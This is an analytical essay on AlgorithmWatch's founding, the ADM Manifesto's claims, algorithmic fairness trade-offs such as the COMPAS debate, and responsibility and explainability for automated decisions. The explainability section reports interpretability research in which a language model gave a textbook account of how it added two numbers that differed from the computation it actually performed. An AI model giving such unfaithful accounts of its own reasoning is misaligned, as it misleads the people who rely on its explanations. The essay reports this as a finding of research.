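# Lorena Jaume-Palasí, the founding of AlgorithmWatch and the ADM Manifesto

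## How AlgorithmWatch was founded and what its manifesto says

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies how automated decisions affect people and campaigns for democratic control over them. Four people launched it on 4 May 2016: the legal philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí, the journalist Matthias Spielkamp, the data journalist Lorenz Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. They had no funding, only a name, a mission statement and the ADM Manifesto, a text of fewer than 200 words. In 2025 the organisation had an average of 27 employees and an income of about €2 million, nearly all of it from grants, according to its auditor's report, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung GmbH's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026).

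ADM stands for algorithmic decision making, which AlgorithmWatch also calls automated decision-making. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure precise enough for a computer to carry out. The founders used "ADM" for the whole process of gathering data, analysing and interpreting it by algorithm, and acting on the result. In credit scoring, for example, a company collects records about someone and computes a score from them, which helps determine whether that person gets a mortgage or a phone contract. Applicants seldom learn how their score was calculated. A process is called a black box when the people it affects can't see how it works. Algorithmic accountability is the principle that those who build and use such processes must answer for the results.

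### The four founders

Jaume-Palasí came to the subject from philosophy and internet policy. According to *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, an undated author profile in Internet Policy Review, she taught practical philosophy at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) and was writing a doctorate there on moral conflicts. Her main research interest was privacy and anonymity, which she approached through legal philosophy. She also coordinated work on global internet governance at Berlin's Internet & Society Collaboratory and occasionally wrote for iRights.info, an online magazine on copyright that Spielkamp had co-founded.

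The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum is one of the main venues where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners negotiate how to run the internet. Jaume-Palasí co-founded a working group there, the Dynamic Coalition on Publicness, according to a later biography, IDEES's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*. By 2018 she headed the secretariat of the forum's German section, according to her speaker's biography for re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. Neither biography gives a start date for these roles.

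Jaume-Palasí held several posts at once around the time of the launch. In the slides for her launch talk, *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, Zweig listed Jaume-Palasí as a legal philosopher at LMU Munich. Seven weeks later, in a talk to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Zweig listed her as a staff member of iRights.Lab, a think tank on digital policy (*Virtuelle öffentliche Räume*, 2016). At a European internet-governance meeting that year, Spielkamp organised a workshop on behalf of AlgorithmWatch about holding algorithms accountable, while Jaume-Palasí served as the workshop's reporter for the host (EuroDIG, *Signed, sealed*, 2016).

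Her co-founders were better known to the German public. Spielkamp sat on the board of the German section of Reporters Without Borders. Matzat had founded lokaler.de and was an early practitioner of data journalism. Both men had won Grimme awards, which honour German media work. Zweig was a professor at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern who specialised in algorithms. Two of the four founders were therefore journalists, which fits the project's origin as a question about journalism.

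### From a failed grant application to a manifesto

The account of how the founders came together comes only from Spielkamp. He gave it in a book chapter, Spielkamp (2017), *AlgorithmWatch*; in an interview with Odenthal (2018), *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*; and in a Hamburg keynote that the media scholar Axel Bruns wrote up in Bruns (2025), *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*.

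Spielkamp gave the fullest account of the founding to Odenthal. He said he had spent four years trying to raise money for workshops on the role of journalists in algorithmic accountability, but the donors he approached were sceptical and did not know what he was talking about. He then applied with Matzat and Zweig to the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder of research. Their application included a project on predictive policing, the use of crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The foundation also turned them down.

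Later, Matzat emailed Spielkamp that he had reserved the Twitter name and web domain "Algorithmwatch". That settled the matter for Spielkamp. Reversing the usual order, the group planned to publish a mission statement and a manifesto first, show that the public needed this discussion, and hope that money followed. The first funding arrived a year later.

In the 2017 chapter, Spielkamp instead begins with *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, a report by the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos on how to investigate black boxes. He writes that in early 2015 the report set off a debate in a small international community of journalists, which led to a group of four people who wondered how to draw attention to the issue in Europe. The keynote gave a reason for founding an organisation. According to Bruns's summary, the work called for a journalist's speed and style more than an academic's,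 but newsrooms were too precarious to take it on, which left room for an organisation with philanthropic funding.

These versions are consistent if Diakopoulos gave the effort its form and vocabulary. He can hardly have started it, because fundraising began in about 2012, four years before the launch in May 2016.

It is less clear when Jaume-Palasí joined. In the 2018 interview, Spielkamp leaves her out of his account of the Volkswagen application, saying that "the three of us" were convinced that something had to happen. The 2017 chapter, however, includes a philosopher in the group from the beginning. Perhaps she took part in the early conversations without being an applicant, or perhaps Spielkamp condensed the sequence of events in the chapter. She was one of the four by the day of the launch. She and Spielkamp already had iRights in common, which is a likely route into the group, though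 no source confirms it.

### Three founding dates

Published accounts date the founding to the end of 2015, May 2016 or 2017. The earliest date comes from Odenthal's introduction to his interview with Spielkamp, who gives no date in his answers. The group could plausibly have taken shape then, but no firmer evidence supports the date.

AlgorithmWatch launched publicly on 4 May 2016. On its website, it announced in German and English that it was starting "today" and linked to the manifesto and the mission statement (AlgorithmWatch, 2016). Bruns writes that the launch took place at that year's re:publica.

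AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* gives 2017 as the year AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status, was established. An older page on the site credits all four with founding the "initiative" and names Matzat and Spielkamp as the people running the company. A later press release about a new shareholder does not distinguish the initiative from the company. It gives 2017 as the founding year of the organisation and describes only Matzat and Spielkamp as co-founders. Readers who rely on that release alone will miss the roles of Jaume-Palasí and Zweig and the year the manifesto appeared.

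The exact date of AlgorithmWatch's registration as a company is not established. Its *Legal Notice* gives the entry number, HRB 186522 B at the Charlottenburg district court in Berlin. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung GmbH repeats the number but dates only the latest entry, from April 2025. Fusionbase's *Master Data*, a company database page, shows that an unrelated Berlin company with a higher number, HRB 188163, entered the same register on 14 July 2017. If the court assigns numbers roughly in order, AlgorithmWatch was registered before then. This is an inference, but it would fit Spielkamp's recollection that money arrived a year after the manifesto, since a charity needs a legal form to receive grants easily.

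### The text

The manifesto has three parts: a short preamble, five claims and a definition. In the preamble of the English version, AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, the founders describe ADM as a fact of life that will grow, with "enormous dangers" and "enormous promise". Most ADM procedures, they continue, are black boxes to the people affected. This "is not a law of nature", and it must end. The five claims follow, here partly in paraphrase:

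1. "ADM is never neutral."
2. The creator of an ADM process is responsible for its results, and the designer is not its only creator.
3. ADM has to be intelligible, because otherwise there can be no democratic control over it.
4. Democratic societies have a duty to bring this intelligibility about, through a mix of technologies, regulation and suitable oversight institutions.
5. "We have to decide how much of our freedom we allow ADM to preempt."

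The founders offer no argument for any of these. The preamble gives equal weight to the technology's dangers and its promise, which shows that they do not reject it.

Zweig's slides preserve the German text, which differs from the English in small ways that affect the meaning. The German preamble has no "black boxes" and no "most". It describes ADM processes as withdrawn from the sight of those they affect, which suggests that somebody is withdrawing them. "Intelligible" in the third claim corresponds to *nachvollziehbar*, "able to be followed or retraced", which is closer to checking someone's reasoning than to grasping a subject. The fifth claim differs most, because the German is about how much of our freedom we want to transfer (*übertragen*) to ADM. People transfer something knowingly and might take it back, whereas a process that preempts freedom, as in the English, may do so before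 anybody has made a choice. The sources don't show which version came first.

The definition comes last. People or organisations engage in ADM, on the founders' account, when they:

1. design procedures to gather data;
2. gather the data;
3. design algorithms, which then
4. analyse the data,
5. interpret the results using a "human-defined interpretation model", and
6. "act automatically" on the interpretation, following a "human-defined decision making model".

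A mortgage example from Spielkamp's interview with Aaron Sterniczky for the Green European Journal shows how the steps work. In it, a bank lends to anyone who scores above 97 per cent. If the bank automated everything, it would first choose which records to collect, collect them and commission the software. The software might then compute a score of 96.8 for one applicant. An interpretation model would define what that score means, for instance a certain likelihood of repayment, and a decision model would define what to do about it, in this case by applying the cut-off of 97. The software would then send a refusal. No one at the bank would have looked at the application, but people would have chosen the data, the meaning of the score and the cut-off. The founders put "human-defined" into the definition twice, so the term already includes the premise of their first two claims.

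### Where the definition fails

The manifesto's definition of ADM is flawed for a watchdog's purposes because it includes some things that aren't worth watching and leaves out some that plainly are.

Spielkamp told Sterniczky that, loosely defined, ADM is any technical system that does what only humans did before. By that definition, he said, a machine that sorts peas by size counts as ADM, though it doesn't need a watchdog. He concluded that there is a "sliding scale", with no exact point at which a system begins to matter to society.

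The manifesto's definition is narrower than that loose one, but it still covers a modern pea sorter with a camera. The sorter measures each pea, compares the measurement with a threshold that an engineer chose, and opens a flap, a process that includes all six steps of the definition. The definition excludes a plain sieve, which gathers no data and runs no algorithm. The founders knew they needed a further filter. Zweig told her audience in June 2016 that most algorithms are harmless and that any inspection body should look for the smallest possible set to check. Spielkamp said the organisation still had to set criteria for choosing what to watch.

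More seriously, the definition leaves out software that only informs a human decision. In parts of the United States, judges deciding on release consult a computed score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The score can strongly affect whether someone goes free, but because the judge makes the decision, the software does not meet the last step of the definition, "act automatically".

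Arguing that the software acts when it issues the score would mean that every program that displays a result acts automatically, so the sixth step would no longer exclude anything. A better argument is that the person making the decision often has little real freedom. Zweig wrote that judges have limited attention, that good practice may require them to use the software, and that a judge who ignores a warning and turns out to be wrong is in far more trouble than one who followed it. Spielkamp expected the same of a bank employee faced with the score of 96.8, who would need a specific justification to approve the loan. Where the pressure is that strong, the decision is effectively automatic. Still, some judges will weigh a score against other evidence and depart from it, and it is awkward for a definition to cover judges only when they fail to think.

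Read literally, the manifesto's definition of ADM covers only fully automated systems, although advisory systems were central to the founders' concerns. Predictive policing was part of the failed Volkswagen application, and Zweig used it at the launch as her example of algorithms creating problems. Yet a crime forecast has no effect until a police force sends out a patrol. Zweig's own diagram of how ADM works shows companies, institutions and data scientists beside the last two stages, the interpretation of the result and the decision to act, so it has people where the manifesto has automatic action. Spielkamp later criticised the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for the same limit, telling Sterniczky that its provisions on ADM apply only to "fully automated systems".

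AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement*, which the founders published alongside the manifesto, has wider wording. It covers ADM with "a social relevance", which it defines as processes that serve "to predict or prescribe human action or to make decisions automatically". This includes the risk score and a forecast of who will commit a crime, because both predict human action. It is less clear whether the pea-sorting machine is included. The machine has no social relevance in the ordinary sense, but it does make decisions automatically, which is part of the founders' definition.

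So the two launch texts use "ADM" in different senses, strict in the manifesto and broad in the mission statement. The broad sense prevailed in practice. By 2018 Spielkamp was talking to Odenthal about automated "decision-making or decision-preparation", and about systems that are not always fully automatic but greatly influence the decision that follows. The manifesto's five claims also make more sense if "ADM" is read broadly, because it would be strange to demand democratic control over a program that refuses loans but not over one that helps to keep people in prison.

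### Who wrote it

All four founders endorsed the manifesto. Zweig's slides list their names and professions directly after the five claims. In Odenthal's interview, Spielkamp recalls that "we then sat down and wrote" the two texts, but he does not say who did what. No known record credits a particular claim to a particular person.

The manifesto is evidence of what Jaume-Palasí was willing to put her name to in May 2016, but not of which ideas in it were hers. Its second claim matches the "long chain of responsibility" that Zweig drew in the same slides. Its first claim is close to a joke in Zweig's June talk, which she calls Spielkamp's rule, that all algorithms are objective except the ones made by humans. One could likewise guess that a legal philosopher helped write the sentence about freedom. But people who found an organisation together talk to each other, so a shared idea is poor evidence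 of who wrote a given passage.

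## Why the manifesto says ADM is never neutral, and who it holds responsible

The founders gave no argument for their first two claims, so readers have to supply one. For "ADM is never neutral", a reconstruction might go like this:

1. Building an ADM process requires choices about which data to gather, how to analyse them, how to interpret the result and how to act on it.
2. Each of these choices favours some people or values over others.
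3. Therefore no ADM process is neutral.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it more or less restates the founders' definition of ADM. Zweig and Krafft (2018) list similar choices in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*. Many different people make these choices, which include how to quantify something as vague as an employee's reliability. An employer who counts sick days will mark down the chronically ill, while one who counts missed deadlines may not.

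The second premise is too broad. Several algorithms can find the fastest route between two places, as Zweig and Krafft point out, and all give the same answer, so choosing one over another doesn't favour any traveller. But the argument still holds if at least one choice in the process is value-laden, and a system that judges people almost always involves such a choice.

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, two of the founders, came closest to defending the claim in a 2017 working paper, a year after the launch. *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* describes bias as an inevitable result of the developers' background and upbringing. The two founders wrote the paper on a fellowship from the Bucerius Lab of the ZEIT-Stiftung, a German foundation, and its legal notice lists them as AlgorithmWatch's two executive directors. Kathleen A. Cross translated it into English,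 according to AlgorithmWatch's announcement.

On bias, they rely mainly on a 1996 typology by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which distinguishes three kinds of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build the system, whether or not they intend it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools and from attempts to express human concepts in code. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

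Spielkamp (2019) recounts a deliberate case of the first kind in *Mind The Algorithm*: American Airlines manipulated its booking system, SABRE, to favour its own flights after competitors had begun using it. Yet a list of the ways bias can enter a system does not prove that it always does. Friedman and Nissenbaum also reserved "bias" for systematic and unfair discrimination, which is narrower than a lack of neutrality.

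### Why someone has to choose

An invented example is more convincing than the typology. Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and applies it to two groups of 1,000 people with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
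| Flags that prove correct | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

No programming error causes this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that links these quantities:

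share of non-reoffenders flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × c

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, r is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of reoffenders caught. If r is 75% and c is 60% in both groups, only p differs, and the formula gives 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

The designer could equalise the rates of wrongful flags by raising group B's to 20%, which would mean flagging 160 of its 800 non-reoffenders. If the system still caught 60% of the group's reoffenders, only 120 of its 280 flags, or 43%, would be correct, and a judge would have good reason to trust a flag less when the defendant came from that group. Someone has to decide which inequality is more acceptable, because that can't be calculated.

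On 23 May 2016, nineteen days after the manifesto's launch, the American newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants had been arrested again within two years. Among those not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those rearrested, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

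Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if people with the same rating are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. COMPAS roughly passes this test. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended.

Chouldechova showed why each side could be right by its own standard. The reoffending rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any cut-off that made a high rating equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors somewhere. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

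- a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group;
- people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in each group;
- people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting all three approximately requires one of these to be approximately true.

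Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the figures for how often a high rating proved correct, but has little effect on the gap in wrongful ratings, which was ProPublica's main finding. A deeper problem is that ProPublica, like Northpointe, counted arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its residents' offences will end in arrest, so using arrests to stand for crimes is another choice that can favour one group.

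### Whether "never" is too strong

The impossibility results prove the second premise, but only for some systems. They do not apply where two groups have equal rates, or to the camera-equipped pea sorter that meets the founders' definition of ADM. The sorter favours large peas because an engineer designed it to. If that makes it non-neutral, then every sieve and ruler is non-neutral too, and the claim that ADM is never neutral is true but trivial. If neutrality means not favouring some people over others, the sorter is neutral and the claim is false. The claim is most useful, and very nearly true, when limited to systems with "social relevance", a phrase from the founders' mission statement.

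Even then, ADM is not necessarily worse than a human decision. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds however someone arrives at the scores, so a panel of judges estimating risk faces the same conflict. Zweig and Krafft find it curious that nobody noticed the contradiction earlier, given that human experts also have to choose between kinds of fairness. Yet they suggest that an unavoidable clash between fairness measures is a sign that a situation does not suit ADM, because software oversimplifies. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation, because human judges face the same clash even if they have never noticed it.

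In his interview with Sterniczky, Spielkamp said that data carry society's biases into ADM, but that there are ways to find and correct them in a system. He compared this with correcting bias in people, quoting the researcher Krishna Gummadi's remark that "it's very hard to unbias a human being". He thought automation could make the allocation of unemployment benefits much fairer.

That is a good reply when someone can check the results, as ProPublica did. It is weaker when the decision itself prevents anyone from checking. A bank learns when a borrower fails to repay, but an applicant it turned away can never prove that she would have repaid. Zweig and Krafft call this asymmetric feedback and say it is unclear how it affects systems that keep learning.

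Some biases are not mistakes that better engineering could remove. Spielkamp's 2019 essay describes a model for Austria's public job service that sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work. The middle group was to get more support, and those with high or low chances less. Women with care duties scored lower because employers were less likely to hire them. Even if the prediction were perfectly accurate, the policy would still reinforce their disadvantage. Whether to spend less on people with poor prospects is a political decision, and Spielkamp objected that its defenders presented it as an objective picture of reality.

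In the working paper, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp call for "technology-neutral" ethics. They mean that ethical principles should not be tied to a particular technology, not that technology itself is neutral. Their reason is that digital tools change constantly while the basic conflicts in society hardly change. In their view, ethics is about human action, and programs "do not act; they perform tasks". They therefore reject attempts to build ethics into the machine, for instance by having one algorithm supervise another or by barring certain kinds of data from the analysis.

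Their case against barring data is persuasive, because hiding a characteristic does not end discrimination and can make it harder to detect. ProPublica could compare black and white defendants only because the sheriff's office had recorded their race. But they separate rules for people from rules for technology too sharply. A ban on combining health records with financial records also limits what a company may do, so it governs human action like any other law.

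### Who answers for the result

By the second claim, the creator of an ADM process is responsible for its results, and the designer is not its only creator. The German version on Zweig's launch slides has "creators" in the plural, which fits the idea better. Her "long chain of responsibility" shows who they are. The slides give only stages and roles, but a court's risk score can fill them in:

1. A researcher develops an analytic method, perhaps with no thought of courts.
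2. Computer scientists turn it into software.
3. A data scientist selects this method from those available.
4. Institutions and companies collect data, such as arrest records.
5. A data scientist selects which of these data to use.
6. Data scientists and the institution interpret the result, for example by deciding which scores count as high risk.
7. The institution decides what to do, such as keeping a defendant in jail.

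The effect on society comes after the last step. Zweig wrote "algorithm accountability" beside this effect, followed by candidates with question marks: journalism, society, politics, institutions, companies and law. At the launch, she could say who makes an ADM process but left open who should hold its makers to account.

Blaming everyone in the chain equally would be unfair, because the researcher at the start can hardly foresee every use of an algorithm. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp note that the same algorithm can help someone pick a film and help with cancer research. Their working paper describes degrees of responsibility, which the manifesto does not. How much responsibility a person bears depends on what they could know, what they could control and what alternatives they had. Anyone able to influence a particular step has a duty to intervene there, even if they are not in charge of the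 whole process, much as a passer-by has a duty to help after an accident. Where nobody can foresee how a complex process will develop, they recommend minimising the greatest imminent harm.

This account works well for the overburdened judge. If responsibility follows real freedom to decide, a judge under heavy pressure to obey a score bears less of it, and those who imposed the score on the court bear more. *Liable, but Not in Control?*, an article in *Policy & Internet*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a human merely rubber-stamps the computer's output.

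Responsibility shared by so many people may end up binding none of them. The researcher can blame the data, the data scientist can blame the court's instructions, and the court can blame the score. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an even harder situation, in which several organisations are linked by flows of data and produce the result together. No single contribution need look wrong. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp count even the user of a personalised news feed among those who shape it, since the feed adapts to her. Her share must be tiny, but they give no method for measuring anybody's.

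Responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, so part of the worry is mistaken. Two people who carry out a robbery together are each fully guilty. But a defendant who has been wrongly flagged still needs to know whom to challenge. Spielkamp's 2019 essay suggests an answer in its treatment of the Austrian case, where those who made the political decision must justify it and the algorithm merely carries it out. If the institution that acts had to answer first, and was left to pursue its suppliers, the defendant would know whom to challenge. The second claim is compatible with this rule but does not state it.

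### Whether a machine could be responsible

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that machines cannot be held responsible. In their view, people are responsible for an action when they control their intentions through reasons and are free to choose, and machines can neither reason in the relevant sense nor choose freely.

They base the claim about reasoning on theorems that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. They also quote the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who concludes from these theorems that complex reasoning is not a causal process. Nida-Rümelin held a chair at LMU Munich, where Jaume-Palasí taught, and the argument may have reached the paper through that connection.

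First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A formula in this language is valid if it is true under every possible interpretation of its terms. Church and Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every formula, whether it is valid. But every valid formula has a proof, and a machine that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually find it. For some formulas that are not valid, the search never ends.

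Neither people nor algorithms can prove "Socrates is a person" by logic, though the paper uses it as an example of what an algorithm cannot prove. No proof exists because the sentence is true under some interpretations and false under others. A computer can easily show this by producing an interpretation that makes it false. People learn that Socrates was a person from history. The theorems don't give humans any advantage either, since no one has shown that people can settle every formula.

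The premise that machines cannot carry out complex logic was already false when the paper appeared. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 2014 a team led by the mathematician Thomas Hales completed a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack spheres. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a program to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. They showed that however the positive whole numbers are split into two sets, at least one set contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². A second program checked the proof, which was about 200 terabytes.

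The remaining premises, that machines lack intention and freedom, are plausible enough for a credit score even without an argument from logic. The software finds a pattern and outputs a probability; it has no aim of its own and could not decide to do otherwise. As a claim about every possible machine, the argument is much weaker, because Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp apply two standards. They say that human freedom is never absolute, depends on circumstances and comes in degrees. But they rule machines out for lacking an autonomy that originates in the agent regardless of external conditions, which by their own account people do not fully have either. If freedom comes in degrees, they would need to show that a machine can never have any, but they assert this without arguing for it.

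The manifesto's second claim does not depend on it. Even if some future system were partly responsible for its actions, its makers and users would still be responsible, just as an employer is still responsible when an employee is also at fault. Spielkamp later defended human responsibility without mentioning Church and Turing. He wrote in 2019 that a self-driving car may learn to recognise obstacles better over time, but that people had decided it should avoid them.

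## What intelligibility and democratic control require

The manifesto's third and fourth claims form one argument. People cannot control a process that nobody acting for them understands, and most ADM processes are opaque to the people they affect. A democracy that wants to control ADM therefore has to make it intelligible, and the founders propose doing this through technologies, regulation and oversight institutions.

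The argument's first premise is about the people who exercise control for the public, and its second is about the people affected. These groups can have very different access. Borrowers could not see how SCHUFA, Germany's main private credit-scoring company, weighted their data, but data protection officials could inspect everything. Spielkamp told Odenthal that the officials lacked the expertise to do this properly. If he was right, the officials needed more expertise and borrowers who wanted to dispute their scores needed more information, so solving one problem would not have solved the other.

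Control does not always require knowing how something works inside, either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it acts on the body, and regulators approve drugs largely on the basis of trial results. The third claim is plausible only if a system can also count as intelligible when people know what it does and how well it does it.

### Retracing a decision and understanding a system

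The German word *nachvollziehbar* means that something can be retraced, which is different from being intelligible, and a system can be either one without the other. Suppose a credit score adds up 200 weighted factors. An applicant with the formula and her own data could retrace the result exactly and still not know why her postcode counts against her. A doctor may understand what an image-recognition program is for and how often it errs without being able to retrace a single diagnosis.

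Someone who disputes a result needs to retrace how the system reached it, while someone deciding whether a hospital or a court should use the system at all needs to understand how it works. The founders wanted democratic control, which includes both tasks, so neither language version of the manifesto fully expresses what they were demanding.

### What there is to explain

People who call for intelligible ADM may have any of four things in mind. For a bank's lending software, they are:

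- the source code, meaning the instructions that the programmers wrote;
- the logic of one decision, such as why this applicant scored 96.8;
- the system's purpose and performance, meaning what the bank wants to predict and how often the predictions come true;
- the effect on society, for instance whether whole neighbourhoods lose access to credit.

Spielkamp told Sterniczky that looking at the source code is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding the consequences of an ADM system. He wanted people to be able to understand what a system is supposed to do and whether it does it. ProPublica's investigation supports his view that the code isn't necessary, because the reporters exposed COMPAS's unequal errors without having its formula. The code can also be insufficient, since a bank's cut-off, for example, may appear only in its lending policy. If the software learns from data,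 the programmers' code shows how it learns but not what it has learned.

Judging a system by its results has a weakness too, because a system may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers found the difference without needing the code, but only by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven on the road.

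Disclosure also achieves little if people can't act on it. Spielkamp told Odenthal that transparency can only be a basis, not a goal in itself. His example was the 60-page privacy statement, which details what a company does with people's data but overwhelms them. Even someone who fully understood Facebook's statement could not switch to an equivalent service, because in his view none existed.

Too much openness can even do harm, as Zweig warned in June 2016. Her example was PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. Website operators began to manipulate it once it was public. German law keeps the workings of automated tax assessment secret for a similar reason. But the danger varies. A website owner can buy links without improving the site, whereas a borrower who starts paying on time because she learns that late payments lower her score has done what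 the lender hoped for. Secrecy is most defensible where people can easily change a measurement without changing what it measures.

In November 2018, Jaume-Palasí reported the same disagreements from a group discussion about explainability in Paris. The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Who is in Charge?* (2018), records three positions. Some participants would have been satisfied with knowing which data a system used. Others also wanted to know how it weighted the data, which raised the fear of manipulation. Still others focused on results, such as whether the system discriminates and why. She took the lack of agreement as evidence that an explanation depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

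Later in the session, a speaker distinguished explanation from transparency: "An explanation is reconstruction. It's always a justification." The transcript does not name the speaker, but Digital Watch's *Who is in charge?* (2018) attributes the remark to Jaume-Palasí.

A reason given after a decision may have played no part in making it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear example. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that generates text, added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A lender that asked such a model why it had refused an applicant could likewise get a respectable reason that was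 not the real one. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Harm to groups

In the 2017 working paper, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argued that algorithms work on groups, while ethics and law mostly protect individuals. Jaume-Palasí made the same argument on her own in Paris. She said that some groups were already being treated differently without any individual harm that a person could prove or seek redress for. She added that Western democracies could learn from debates about collective rights in the Global South.

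The working paper sorts algorithmic processes by what they affect:

- The societal frame is the infrastructure through which people meet, exercise their rights and reach shared goods. Examples are a village square, a transport network, Facebook and Google's search engine. A small, identifiable group controls each of them.
- Collective goods, such as knowledge, should be open for everyone to use and shape. Since many people shape them, it is harder to say who is responsible for what.
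- Individual goods concern particular people. Some are services that people choose, such as fitness trackers. Others are services that third parties use to judge them, such as credit scores, which people can rarely avoid and may not know about.

These categories matter because different rules suit them. Consent works reasonably well for a fitness tracker but not for a credit score the applicant never asked for. Public authorities that control a societal frame already have strict duties of accountability, and the two authors ask whether private owners of such frames should have special duties too.

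Their main example is predictive policing software that processes no personal data, so data protection law does not apply to it. The example belongs to the societal frame, in which they include the organisation of state security. When a forecast leads the police to send more patrols to a district, residents and visitors may take the patrols as a sign of serious danger, until the district becomes a no-go area. Spielkamp said that the systems in use in Germany relied only on crime statistics, though he called the stigmatised district "just a scenario".

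The forecasts can also reinforce themselves. Two districts might each have 100 thefts a month, with the police recording 40 of them in each. If the police respond to a forecast by sending extra patrols to one district and then record 60 thefts there, the next forecast will rate that district as more dangerous, although crime has not changed. The effect is weaker for burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

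Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp go too far when they say that no individual suffers discrimination here because residents can move elsewhere in the city. Moving is expensive, and someone whom the police stop every week has suffered personally. Their point about proof is stronger, because each resident's loss may be small and only a comparison between districts would reveal the pattern.

The law could already deal with some harms of this kind. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres up, out of residents' reach, in a mainly Roma district. In other districts the meters were below two metres. A shopkeeper who was not Roma had complained, and the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too. So an individual can sometimes challenge a measure that stigmatises a whole district.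 But her case depended on the district's ethnic make-up and concerned a commercial service. Residents of a district that is merely poor would find it much harder to challenge a police forecast.

### Whether to ban sensitive data

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp also object to barring data such as ethnic origin from the analysis, because the analysis needs to compare groups. They add that treating such facts as private can make matters worse. In their deliberately pointed example, a society that declared pregnancy purely private to prevent discrimination would have to hide pregnant women from public view.

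The example fails because a rule about what an employer may consider does not hide anyone. German employers generally may not ask applicants whether they are pregnant, yet pregnant women still go to work and walk down the street. The two authors also claim that people act more justly the more information they have, but a recruiter who learns of a pregnancy may reject the applicant.

Their point about detection holds, because an organisation can exclude data from its decisions and still use the data to check them. For instance, an employer could withhold applicants' sex from its software while an auditor uses that information to compare how many women and men the software rejects.

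The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally gave only providers of "high-risk" systems special permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. However, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

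### Who should inspect

In June 2016 Zweig proposed an independent, non-profit body that would test algorithms, award seals of approval and perhaps do research. She nicknamed it the "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the associations that inspect German cars. She also wanted each algorithm to come with a leaflet like those in medicine packets, stating what problem it "cures", where it applies, what it assumes and what side effects it has. The leaflet would make the algorithm's purpose and performance intelligible without publishing any code.

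Zweig thought the list for inspection could stay short because product liability and competition would take care of many algorithms: insurers have an interest in correct ones, and rivals can offer more neutral ones. Neither mechanism helps a defendant, who can't choose which software the court uses, or a loan applicant, who is not the scoring company's customer. By her own criteria, the body should start with systems that third parties use to judge people.

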